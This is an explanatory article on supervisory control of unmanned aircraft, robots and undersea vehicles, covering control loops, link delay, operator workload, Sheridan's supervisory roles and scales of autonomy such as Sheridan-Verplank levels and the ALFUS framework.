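# Supervisory control of unmanned vehicles and the choice of their level of autonomy

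## Unmanned vehicles and the work of controlling them

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a vessel with nobody on board to steer it. Armed forces use such vehicles for reconnaissance and attack, while surveyors, farmers, firefighters and film crews mostly use small ones to carry cameras. Nearly all of them still depend on a person elsewhere, who steers the vehicle by hand, gives it a route, or gives it a job and watches the result. In supervisory control, a computer does the steering and a person only instructs and monitors it from time to time. Designers must decide how much of the work to hand over to the computer, which is difficult because a person who does less also tends to know less about what is going on.

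Aircraft show the difficulty most clearly. A ground robot that runs into trouble can usually stop and wait for instructions. An aeroplane cannot.

### The aircraft and everything attached to it

An unmanned air vehicle (UAV), or drone, is one part of a larger system. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) adopted the term "unmanned aircraft system" to emphasize this. The system includes the aircraft, its sensors, the radio link, the ground station and the crew. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, the system for the Reaper, a large armed reconnaissance aircraft, includes several aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link, spare equipment, and enough operators and mechanics for missions around the clock. The basic flight crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator.

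These two operators sit in front of screens. They can't feel turbulence or hear the engine, and the camera gives them only a narrow view. Everything they know about the aircraft comes through the link, so the link's weaknesses limit what they can know.

One weakness is delay. The Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, had a direct radio link that worked out to about 100 nautical miles (185 km), according to an operating concept hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Beyond that range the signal has to go by satellite. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and back down. A pilot who moves the stick sees the effect only after two such trips, or about half a second plus processing time. The delay hardly matters at cruising height, but in a gust a few metres above a runway, the drift the pilot saw is already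 half a second old by the time the correction reaches the aircraft, so the pilot will easily overcorrect. The U.S. Air Force therefore had a crew near the runway fly the Predator's takeoff and landing over the direct link, while a crew in the United States flew it in between.

The other weakness of the link is that it can fail. The Office of the Secretary of Defense noted that in Iraq and Afghanistan, friendly transmitters broke the link more often than hostile ones did, and city streets could cut a high-bandwidth connection even at short distances. Radio frequencies were so scarce that many systems flew one aircraft at a time, although the equipment could handle several. A UAV that loses its link has to keep itself in the air until the link returns, so some autonomy is necessary for safety, whether or not it saves labour.

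### Three nested loops

A control loop is a cycle of measuring something, comparing the measurement with a target, and correcting the difference, as a thermostat does. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) divides the work of operating a UAV into three nested control loops.

The innermost control loop is motion control, which means keeping the aircraft in stable flight. The laws of aerodynamics determine what this requires and how quickly it must be done, and a human who does it relies on trained reflex. The next loop is navigation, which means getting from one waypoint (a preset point on the map) to the next, arriving on time, and staying out of no-fly zones and threatened areas. The outermost loop is mission management, in which someone uses judgement and experience to interpret the sensor data and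 decide what to do next.

Alongside these three loops, the operator monitors the vehicle's health: fuel or battery, engine temperature, and the state of the link. Cummings and colleagues draw this loop with a dashed line because the operator attends to it only intermittently. When the operator gets busy with something else, health monitoring gets much lower priority.

The loops depend on each other in only one direction. To photograph a bridge, the aircraft must navigate to it, and it can follow a route only if it responds to its controls. A stall therefore disrupts both navigation and photography, but a badly chosen target does not make the aircraft crash.

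The operator must therefore attend to the loops in a strict order of priority, starting with the innermost, flying the aircraft. Doing this by hand takes up so much mental capacity that little is left for navigation and mission management. Cummings and colleagues attribute numerous Predator crashes to violations of this order, in which operators were either overloaded or attending to the wrong loop, but they do not analyze any individual crash to show this.

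*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes a study in which participants had to find and shoot at targets as a tank gunner would, answer messages from a crew, and look after a ground robot. They performed worse when several complex tasks came at once. When the robot was partly autonomous, they could concentrate on the demanding tasks and only monitor the robot, stepping in when necessary.

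### One survey flight, flown three ways

Suppose a surveyor wants to map a quarry 600 metres long and 400 metres wide from overlapping photographs taken by a small fixed-wing UAV. With flight lines 40 metres apart, the job needs eleven passes. Including turns, the UAV flies a little over seven kilometres, which takes about eight minutes at 15 metres per second.

When flying by hand, the surveyor holds a transmitter with two sticks and works in all three loops at once. For eight minutes, the surveyor levels the wings after each gust while trying to follow lines that exist only on paper. If the surveyor glances down at the battery reading, the aeroplane wobbles and a photograph blurs. Most people would ask a colleague to read out the position and watch the camera, which means one small aeroplane needs a crew of two.

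With waypoints, the surveyor does most of the work before takeoff, marking 22 points on a map (two for each pass) and setting the height and speed. An autopilot then keeps the aircraft level and steers it from point to point. The surveyor's remaining duties are roughly those that *A Review on the State of the Art in Copter Drones* lists for UAV operators in general: planning the mission, setting the flight parameters, monitoring the data and making decisions based on them. If a crane has gone up across the seventh line since the map was drawn, the surveyor has to notice it and move the points.

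To set only a goal, the surveyor outlines the quarry on a screen and specifies a resolution, such as three centimetres of ground per pixel. Software computes the height, spacing and order of the flight lines. A capable system also checks the photographs in flight, repeats a blurred strip and returns home when the battery runs low, so it takes over some of the mission management and health monitoring. The surveyor only watches for most of the eight minutes, but still has to decide whether the crane matters and whether to call off the flight because people have walked into the quarry.

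### Workload and situation awareness

Two ideas from the psychology of work explain why the surveyor with nothing to do may not be the best off of the three.

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on the operator. The survey *Human Mental Workload* counts at least 48 definitions of it, many based on the idea that people have a limited capacity for processing information. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* defines workload as the share of that capacity that the task requires, and describes its relation to performance as an upside-down U, with performance highest at moderate workload. People make mistakes when they have too much to do, and also when they have too little, because they get bored and their attention drifts. The surveyor with the sticks risks overload, and the one who set only a goal risks boredom. Chen and colleagues therefore want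 designers to aim for a workload that challenges the operator but stays manageable.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what comes next. In the quarry, the surveyor perceives that the battery stands at 40 per cent and that the aircraft has slowed on its westward passes. Understanding means inferring from these two readings that a headwind is draining the battery faster than the plan assumed. Anticipation means realising that the aircraft will not have enough charge to get home if it completes the eleventh pass, and a surveyor who reads both numbers correctly may still not realise this.

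Workload and situation awareness affect each other. An overloaded operator has no attention to spare for the wider picture. Reducing workload should therefore help, but Cummings and colleagues point out that automation introduced to do this can also erode situation awareness, make people complacent, let their skills fade and sometimes even add to their workload. An operator may also have to take over when the automation fails, after a long period with little reason to keep track of what is happening.

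### Which loops machines took over, and when

*I think, therefore I hit*, a study of brain activity during complex tasks, notes that manual tasks in aviation are often the easiest to automate. People are left to plan, decide and monitor. Unmanned aviation has roughly followed this pattern, with automation starting in the inner control loops and moving outward.

Remote control and automatic control of aircraft with no pilot on board are both more than a century old. Hobbs's *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* shows, among the early machines, Archibald Low's radio-controlled aircraft of 1917 and the Kettering Bug of 1918. Low's aircraft kept a human in the motion-control loop by radio. The Bug, a flying bomb, had no radio link. It used a gyroscope to hold its course and a barometer to hold its height, which gave it crude control of its own motion but very little other capability.

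Takeoff and landing were the last parts of the flight to be automated. As late as 2005 the US Navy was training "external pilots" to fly the Pioneer, a small reconnaissance UAV, by eye from beside the runway. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, they practiced for about 80 hours with scale models and 22 with the Pioneer itself. The MQ-9A version of the Reaper also needed manual control for takeoff and landing, but its successor, the MQ-9B, did not. In a demonstration reported by AINonline (2018), a crew in California used only a satellite link to taxi an MQ-9B at an airfield in Arizona, some 300 miles away, and start six automatic takeoffs and landings. The half-second delay mattered much less because nobody was landing the aircraft by hand.

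The Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance jet, is the landmark in automated navigation. By 2005 it had shown that it could fly a preplanned route without manual control, from takeoff until it rolled to a stop. That was more than a decade before the MQ-9B demonstration, so a lack of technology is unlikely to have been the reason pilots kept landing Reapers by hand. Cummings and colleagues called the problem cultural. They wrote that every UAV of 2007 could have run its motion control automatically, but some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" it. By contrast, the experimenters in all the multiple-vehicle control studies that Cummings and colleagues compared had automated motion control, and none had thought the decision worth discussing.

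Mission management is now the frontier of automation. In 2007 Cummings and colleagues still held that automation could not, in general, do the reasoning this loop requires. Onboard software has since taken over parts of it. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A, an unmanned combat jet, while both aircraft were in the air. The jet's software turned the instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot was supervising only one unmanned aircraft.

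The programme behind that flight, the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, is past the prototype stage. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the service ordered two types into production in June 2026 and opened a separate competition, among six companies, for the software that will operate them. It wants to be able to move that software between aircraft types, so in effect it can buy mission management separately from the airframe. The Air Force then tested the aircraft with live missiles, most recently with a YFQ-42A over the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) gives December as the expected date of a validation event. People have kept the decision to release weapons throughout, and the Air Force stressed this human oversight when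 it announced the first of these firings, in July.

### The wish for smaller crews

Much of the push for autonomy has come from the wish to reduce staffing. The Predator and the Shadow, a smaller army UAV, each needed a crew of two, so taking the pilot out of the aircraft had not saved labour. Military planners wanted one operator for several aircraft. The 2005 roadmap, as quoted by Cummings and colleagues, called for research into the conditions under which a single pilot might be allowed to control several aircraft. Four years later an Air Force plan, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), foresaw one pilot directing enough UAVs to swarm an enemy. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* then cited the burden on manpower and the reliance on fast, uninterrupted communication links as reasons for more autonomy.

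However, the two people at the controls are a small part of that burden. Keeping one Predator or Reaper on patrol around the clock took about 170 people, according to figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. The U.S. Air Force says they came from more than 30 career fields and included mechanics, intelligence staff and weather forecasters. The Guardian's chart *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 30 people in the video crew alone.

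The Global Hawk took off, navigated and landed by itself, yet one patrol needed around 260 people, some 90 more than a patrol by Predators and Reapers, which pilots flew by hand at takeoff and landing. An Air Force spokesman cautioned Air & Space Forces Magazine against a direct comparison because the Global Hawk gathers intelligence on a vastly different scale. That difference also explains the larger staff. About 160 of the 260 were analysts studying the images, and automating the flying did not reduce the number of images they had to study.

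## What supervisory control is

The operators of a Global Hawk controlled it by deciding where it went and what it looked at, without flying it by hand. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out the standard account of this kind of control from the 1960s onward. He began with robot arms for the Moon and the sea floor.

### Sheridan's definition

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give a strict definition of supervisory control, in which one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it. The computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as a rudder or a gripper) and the surroundings.

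The word "intermittently" excludes a pilot who steers continuously. A supervisor may send a command every few seconds or once an hour, and the vehicle keeps operating in between. The supervisor's information also comes through the computer, which condenses a stream of measurements into something a person can take in. The computer also checks the results of its own actions and corrects them without waiting for a command. When a gust pushes a UAV off course, the autopilot steers it back, and the operator may never know it happened.

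The term "supervisory control" comes from the way a manager supervises office staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to get involved.

Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense, in which a computer stands between the person and the machine. It may combine raw data into a readable display, or expand a short command into many small movements, without checking the results. Under the strict definition, a robot arm unscrewing a nut turns it, pulls to test whether it has come free, and repeats until it has. In the looser sense, the computer might translate "unscrew" into ten half-turns of the wrist, and the arm would make all ten even if the nut fell off after four. The supervisor may not be able to tell which kind of system this is, because in both cases everything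 passes through the computer. The difference becomes apparent when something unexpected happens, which for an aircraft in gusty air is every few seconds, so the strict sense is the useful one for unmanned vehicles.

The definition does not require a clever machine. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the closing doors. Sheridan points out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the operator does not have to be far from the machine either.

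When the operator is far from the task, two computers usually share the work. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, puts one near the person, where it helps with planning, commands and monitoring, and the other near the task, where it closes the control loop. For a UAV, these are the ground station and the autopilot. Because the autopilot makes the fast corrections on board, a slow or low-bandwidth link can delay new instructions without making the aircraft unstable. One ground station can also serve many autopilots, which makes the arrangement appealing to anyone who wants one operator to supervise several aircraft.

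### Delay in space and under the sea

The first modern remote manipulators date from around 1945. An operator outside a radioactive "hot cell" moved a master arm, and a mechanical linkage made a slave arm inside the cell copy the movement at once. In space flight, distance delays the response. When Apollo astronauts on the Moon spoke to Houston, they waited almost three seconds for an acknowledgement, according to ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017). Most of that was the signal's travel time, and an operator on Earth moving an arm on the Moon would face the same delay.

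Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested how delay affects a simple manipulation task. In some circumstances, they could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. This is possible because people adopt a "move and wait" strategy, in which they make a small movement and stop until they can see the result before making the next one. Ten such waits add about half a minute to a task on the Moon. If the arm also sends contact forces back to the operator's hand, the delay in those forces makes the control unstable.

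Sheridan and William Ferrell (1967) proposed using a remote computer-controlled machine that could make limited decisions of its own under an operator's supervision. The operator would then wait once for each instruction instead of once for each movement. There is hardly an alternative on Mars, where, according to ASU News, it takes a day or more from deciding to examine a rock to receiving the Curiosity rover's raw data.

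Communication with an undersea vehicle is slow even over short distances, because a vehicle without a cable has to use sound. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, put the speed of sound in water at about 1,600 metres per second. They put the capacity of an acoustic link at 30,000 bits per second, a hundredth of what an optical fibre carried, so even a crude picture of 128 by 128 pixels took two seconds to send. At a depth of 1,600 metres, a command would take one second to reach the vehicle, and the picture showing its effect would take one second to come up and two more to arrive in full, so the operator would wait four seconds to see the result. A cable would avoid most of this delay, but at great depth its weight and drag hamper the vehicle.

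*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how well people could search, recover objects and manipulate things underwater through remote machines, given the sensors, communications and degree of automation. The US Navy's research office funded the review, which paid particular attention to supervisory control of partly autonomous vehicles. People now remember the report mainly for its ten-level scale of automation.

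Besides handing work to the machine, another possible answer to delay was to improve the operator's display. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank superimposed a prediction of the vehicle's movement on the slow video or sonar picture so that the operator could keep steering by hand. In simulation, this gave good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

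### The SUPERMAN experiments

Delay is a good reason for supervisory control, but Brooks and Sheridan wanted to know whether it would also help without one. They connected a computer to a master-slave arm with six degrees of freedom and named the system SUPERMAN. On each of six tasks typical of undersea work, they compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control: switches, a joystick, a master arm, and a master arm that also let the operator feel the forces on the slave arm. The operators watched through one or two television cameras, with a good picture and no delay.

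Under supervisory control, the operator did whatever was hard to specify in advance and the computer did the rest. To remove a nut, the operator guided the hand onto it and signaled the computer, which then turned, pulled and tested until the nut came off.

| Task | The person's part under supervisory control | Manual methods that were slower |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool | Press a button | All except the master arm with force feedback |
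| Return a tool | Press a button | All except the master arm with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Place the hand on the nut | All except the master arm with force feedback |
| Open or close a valve | Place the hand on the valve | All with one camera; only the more complex methods with two |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Grip each block and choose a bucket | Joystick and switches |
| Dig | Place the shovel | Joystick and switches |

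The master arm with force feedback was slightly faster overall than supervisory control. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan attribute this to the computer's calculation time and to its rigid movements, which were less fluid and adaptive than a person's. But operators were more prone to errors with the master arm. Supervisory control reduced errors in general, though it introduced a new one. In the block-sorting task, operators sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket.

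The study was small, with three people doing four of the tasks and only one doing the valve and digging tasks. The experienced operator, with more than 200 hours of practice, was Brooks himself. For the nut and valve tasks, Brooks and Sheridan calculated the supervised time by adding the time people took to reach the object under manual control to the computer's fixed working time. They did not run the full supervised version, so the result omits any time lost in the handover. The ranking of the crude manual methods is probably reliable, since the joystick and switches lost on every task. The narrow win for force feedback is less reliable.

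Untrained operators gained more from supervisory control than trained ones did, perhaps because the computer supplied the skill they lacked. Operators complained of fatigue and boredom when working by hand and needed rests between runs, but they did the supervised runs back to back without complaint. Brooks and Sheridan had not set out to measure this and noticed it only afterwards. They expected a delay to increase the advantage of supervisory control but had not yet tested this.

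### Five roles on one flight

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles, normally in this order: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Suppose a water authority sends a multicopter along six kilometres of river dike after a week of rain, with a thermal camera to look for leaks.

The operator plans before the aircraft moves, deciding how low it must fly for a wet patch to show up (40 metres, say), how fast it can fly without blurring the picture (12 metres per second), how much battery to keep in reserve, and what should happen if the link fails.

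Teaching means turning the plan into instructions the computer can carry out, such as a route, a height, a speed and a rule for returning home. Some systems shorten this step by letting the operator call up a whole sequence by name, like a play in American football.

During the flight the operator monitors the aircraft's position, battery and thermal picture, and makes small adjustments, such as slowing down over long grass. How closely people monitor depends on trust, and Sheridan and Hennessy stress that perceived trustworthiness is what matters. An operator who distrusts a good autopilot will waste time checking it and may fly by hand instead. Operators can also trust automation too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a study in which relative novices handed a task to an algorithm despite readily available evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

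Intervening means interrupting the automatic flight. When a cold streak appears at the foot of the dike at the second kilometre, the operator stops the aircraft, sends it down for a closer look and then lets it resume its route. Learning happens after landing, when the operator compares the flight with the plan and changes the next plan accordingly.

These roles feed back into each other at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a short loop within monitoring, where the supervisor watches and adjusts, a longer one in which an intervention leads to new instructions, and a very long one in which learning feeds back into planning. On the dike, these loops would take seconds, minutes and days.

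Suppose the operator planned from an old map that doesn't show a power line crossing the dike at the fourth kilometre, with cables hanging at 40 metres. The aircraft follows its instructions and heads for the cables, which it will reach about five and a half minutes into the flight. The operator can make out the pylons on the screen from about 200 metres away, which leaves less than 17 seconds to react. Before takeoff, the operator could have entered a climb to 80 metres between kilometres 3.5 and 4.5 in a moment. An operator who knew about the power line but typed 4.5 instead of 3.5 for the start of the climb would face the same problem, because of bad teaching rather than bad planning. Chen and colleagues note that the need to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction, and that more complex tasks call for more of both. By contrast, no plan could have included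 the location of the leak behind the cold streak, and stopping for it was the purpose of the flight.

### What makes a vehicle subordinate

A highly capable vehicle can still be subordinate to a supervisor, who sets its goals, receives its reports, and can redirect or stop it. This description leaves open whether supervisory control requires all three.

Supervisory control requires a person to set the vehicle's mission. If the software chose the mission, the person receiving its reports would only be watching. The software may choose intermediate goals, such as a way around a storm. It may even block an order to enter a no-fly zone, if whoever is responsible for the flight has set that limit.

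The ability to redirect the system is just as necessary. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. The supervisor need not use this ability, so a flight that goes to plan without any intervention is still supervised.

Reporting is necessary because without it an operator could still send a stop command, but would have no reason to choose that command over another. The frequency of reports can vary. Curiosity's scientists can wait a day for a report because the rover can sit beside a rock until they decide what to do. An aircraft that has been silent for a day, by contrast, is considered missing. All three conditions are therefore necessary, but contact can lapse for as long as the vehicle can keep itself safe.

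### Manual control, teleoperation, full autonomy and teamwork

When a hobbyist pushes the stick of a camera drone forward, the onboard computer tilts the aircraft, keeps it stable and corrects for gusts. The computer closes the motion-control loop, while the hobbyist closes the navigation loop by eye, with constant small movements of the thumb. Whether control is manual or supervisory depends on which loop is meant, and this drone's navigation is manual.

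Sheridan defines teleoperation as extending a person's ability to sense and manipulate to a remote place. The definition doesn't specify whether the person or a computer closes the control loop. A pilot who lands a Predator with a stick is teleoperating it but not supervising it, while an airline pilot watching the autopilot is exercising supervisory control from on board. Both terms apply to what Sheridan called a telerobot. Fong quotes a definition of this as a teleoperator that acts as a robot for short periods while a person monitors it and reprograms it from time to time. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) likewise places direct control and supervisory control at opposite ends of one spectrum. Some sources use "teleoperation" more narrowly. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), a US government glossary, lists teleoperation and semi-autonomous operation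 as separate modes.

"Autonomous" is ambiguous in a similar way. ICAO (2017), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, quotes two descriptions from its manual on remotely piloted aircraft. An autonomous aircraft does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. An autonomous operation is one during which a remotely piloted aircraft flies without such intervention. The first description rules out supervisory control, but the second fits what a well-supervised aircraft does most of the time.

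In a team of equals, either member can propose or reject a goal, and neither has final authority. Chen and colleagues review research that borrows from human teamwork but leaves the operator in charge. In an experiment by Stubbs and colleagues, a software go-between helped some operators of simulated exploration robots with planning and supervised the less autonomous robots. These operators felt that they were collaborating more, better understood what the robots could do, and explored more efficiently.

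### Hard cases

On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force lost "positive control" of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains the term as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, and a manned aircraft brought it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that a fighter's missile knocked out the engine, and that the controller then regained control at the last minute and steered the Reaper into a mountainside. While the link was down, the Reaper could fly but nobody could redirect it, so it was outside supervisory control.

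The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) notes that aviation standards require the system to enter a defined lost-link state when the link is interrupted for too long. The operator can decide beforehand what the aircraft will do in that state, such as circle or fly home. Planning and teaching can thus make up for a gap in monitoring, as long as the plan fits what happens during the gap.

A link can also fail in only one direction. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator that lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, and never came back. After such a failure, an operator may still be able to send commands but can no longer see where the aircraft is or whether it has carried them out.

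A missile that reports its position and accepts a new target in flight meets all the conditions. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, which Chen and colleagues review, participants under time pressure had to choose one of several missiles and redirect it to a target. They often chose an adequate missile instead of finding the best one, but they were still supervising. Unlike a rover, a missile cannot stop and wait for a command. Once it is too close to its target, no command can take effect, so it may be under supervisory control early in its flight but not at the end.

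Supervision of a munition that nobody can recall, such as the Kettering Bug, ends at launch. The Bug's crew could plan and teach before launch, but they could not intervene afterward. They could learn from a miss and aim the next Bug differently, so in a sense they were supervising the bombardment, but not any single Bug in the air.

The last case is the least obvious because the multicopter approaching the power line has its goals from the operator, is sending pictures, and can be stopped with a button. But if the operator is also writing up the leak and looks at the screen only every ten seconds, it can take ten seconds to notice the pylons, five to understand and decide, and one for the command to arrive. By then the aircraft has flown 192 metres, and it needs another 18 to brake, for a total of 210 metres when only 200 were available. Rushing the decision can also make it worse. Chen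 and colleagues cite a study in which airplane pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the information in front of them. An operator with a few seconds to veto an action can be in the same position.

This operator has the authority to stop the aircraft but does not control it, because they cannot stop it in time. Good design can restore that ability. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted systems to give supervisors only the information a decision needs, in the clearest form, and to alert them to trouble. An alarm that went off as soon as the pylons came into view would save the ten seconds the operator spends not looking, and the aircraft would stop with 110 metres to spare.

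## Scales of autonomy, from remote control to full autonomy

We can't tell much about how much a vehicle does by itself from the word "supervised", because an operator may be supervising whether they approve every turn or only read a report after landing. Engineers have built scales to measure this since the 1970s. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page, explains that a scale lets owners know what performance to expect, allows different regulations for different levels, and helps planners forecast how a vehicle will do on a mission. But the scales measure different things, so a vehicle can rank high on one and low on another.

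### Ten levels for a single decision

Several later scales build on the ten levels in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the version that Chen and colleagues adapted from a later paper Sheridan co-wrote.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Find the options, choose and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose from the full list |
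| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choose from the short list |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follow the recommendation or not |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after a yes | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out after a set time unless it gets a no | Veto in time |
| 7 | Acts, then reports as necessary | Read the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when asked | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its software "decides" to | Wait for news |
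| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the person | Nothing |

Suppose a UAV over the sea has too little fuel to get home, and three airfields are within reach. At level 2, the screen lists all three. At level 3, the software removes the one with the short runway, and at level 4 it recommends one of the other two. At level 5, the aircraft turns toward the recommended airfield once the operator presses a button. At level 6, it turns after, say, thirty seconds unless the operator forbids it. At level 7, it turns without waiting and then tells the operator. At level 8, the operator finds out about the diversion only by asking, and at level 9 only if the software judges it worth reporting.

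Levels 2 to 4 of this scale differ in how many options the operator has to consider, and levels 7 to 9 differ in how much the system tells the operator after it acts. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator does not respond. The aircraft stays on its old course at level 5 and heads for the airfield at level 6. Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception, and people perform differently under the two.

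At level 10, nobody can redirect the vehicle, so it is no longer under supervisory control. A person who still watches it is only performing what Chen and colleagues call a vigilance task.

The ten levels apply to individual decisions, so one vehicle can operate at several levels at once. The UAV over the sea may correct for gusts at level 8, where the autopilot moves the control surfaces and the operator learns of it only by checking. In the same minute, it may wait for approval of the diversion at level 5, while the choice of what to photograph may be at level 1. Olson and Wuennenberg give a similar example in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, in which an aircraft reports its position automatically but leaves collision avoidance to the operator because its alarms for approaching aircraft are not reliable enough.

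Olson and Wuennenberg use a different scale, which Billings developed for aviation partly from Sheridan's work. It has seven modes: direct manual control, assisted manual control, shared control, management by delegation, management by consent, management by exception, and autonomous operation. The modes below consent divide control more finely than Sheridan and Verplank's level 1. In shared control, for example, the pilot steers but the computer modifies the commands, so a pilot avoiding another aircraft has to know how the computer will alter the manoeuvre. Under delegation, the operator can hand collision avoidance to the computer, and the display has to show which of them is currently responsible for it. Some aircraft don't offer every mode. The Global Hawk had only a limited manual capability, so its operators could not simply switch to flying it by hand when they disliked what it was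 doing.

Other organisations have reduced the number of levels. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes how the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, grouped the ten levels into four. Level 1 is "manual", levels 2 to 5 are "smart", levels 6 and 7 are "semi-autonomy", and levels 8 to 10 are "autonomy". From level 6, where "semi-autonomy" begins, the computer no longer needs a human's approval before it acts.

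### Four stages and a profile

A scale for decisions leaves out the work before and after them, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

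Two UAVs might be searching for a lost hiker at night. Both scan the hillside with a thermal camera and fly themselves to any point the operator selects. One has software that marks warm shapes on the video, and the other shows only the raw video. Each operator decides which shape deserves a closer look, so both aircraft get the same rating for that decision. But the operator with raw video has to watch it closely for hours, while the other only has to check the marks. This difference appears in the profiles as different levels of analysis.

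The Global Hawk's actions were highly automated but its analysis was much less so, which is why each patrol needed so many analysts.

Bureau Veritas, a certification company, published a scale for ships in 2019 that uses the same four stages. At its middle degree, A2, the system gathers information, analyses it and initiates the action, but a human has the authority to decide and must confirm. At both A3 and A4, the system carries out all four stages. The only difference is that it always informs the human at A3, but does so only in an emergency at A4. A profile of the four stages would therefore be the same for both, even though a supervisor would know much less at A4. Sheridan and Verplank's levels 7 to 9 do differ in how much the system tells the human, so neither scale can replace the other.

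### The ALFUS framework

Huang explains that a measure of autonomy should include the difficulty of the job, using the example of a washing machine, which needs no help during a wash but which few people would call highly autonomous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began holding workshops on how to measure autonomy in 2003, and more than 20 government organisations sent people to the first one. The workshops led to the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, which covers vehicles in the air, on the ground and at sea.

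The framework defines four operating modes:

- In **remote control**, the operator steers continuously while looking directly at the vehicle.
- In **teleoperation**, the operator relies on the vehicle's sensors, and either moves its controls or gives it one small goal after another.
- In **semi-autonomous** operation, the vehicle works by itself between interactions with the operator.
- In **fully autonomous** operation, the vehicle completes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without intervention and while adapting to changing conditions.

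By these definitions, a hobbyist who flies a model aeroplane by watching it from the ground uses remote control, and one who flies it using the picture from its camera uses teleoperation. The National Academies present the four modes as levels of increasing autonomy, but Huang distinguishes modes from levels. The distinction is useful because two rovers can both be semi-autonomous even if one needs help every minute and the other only once a day.

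For a finer measurement, ALFUS has three axes.

Independence from humans can be measured by the share of the mission during which a person is intervening, the share of the plan that a person made in advance, or the kind of command the operator gives. From the lowest level to the highest, the operator commands individual motors, autopilot settings, a route, tasks, tactical goals, strategic goals or the whole mission. ALFUS also includes the operator's workload and whether the vehicle can determine when to contact someone.

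The central measure of environmental complexity is the number of choices open to the vehicle divided by the number that would achieve its task. In an empty field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. At a junction with eight exits, two of which lead to the destination, it is 4. If no choice works, it is infinite. The ratio misses some difficulties. A narrow bridge may offer only one way to go, the right one, so it also scores 1 even though the vehicle could fall off. The working group therefore added a rating for clearance, which counts a bridge only 5 per cent wider than the vehicle as highly restrictive.

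Mission complexity depends on how many subtasks and vehicles are involved, how much information the vehicle needs, how closely it has to work with others, and how much of the plan it must be able to change during the mission.

A weighted average turns the measurements on each axis into a score. The three scores could be averaged again into one number, but Huang warns that this would probably oversimplify. Even the average on a single axis can mislead, because a vehicle with excellent planning software and poor sensors cannot carry out complex tactics. In such cases Huang recommends using the lower score.

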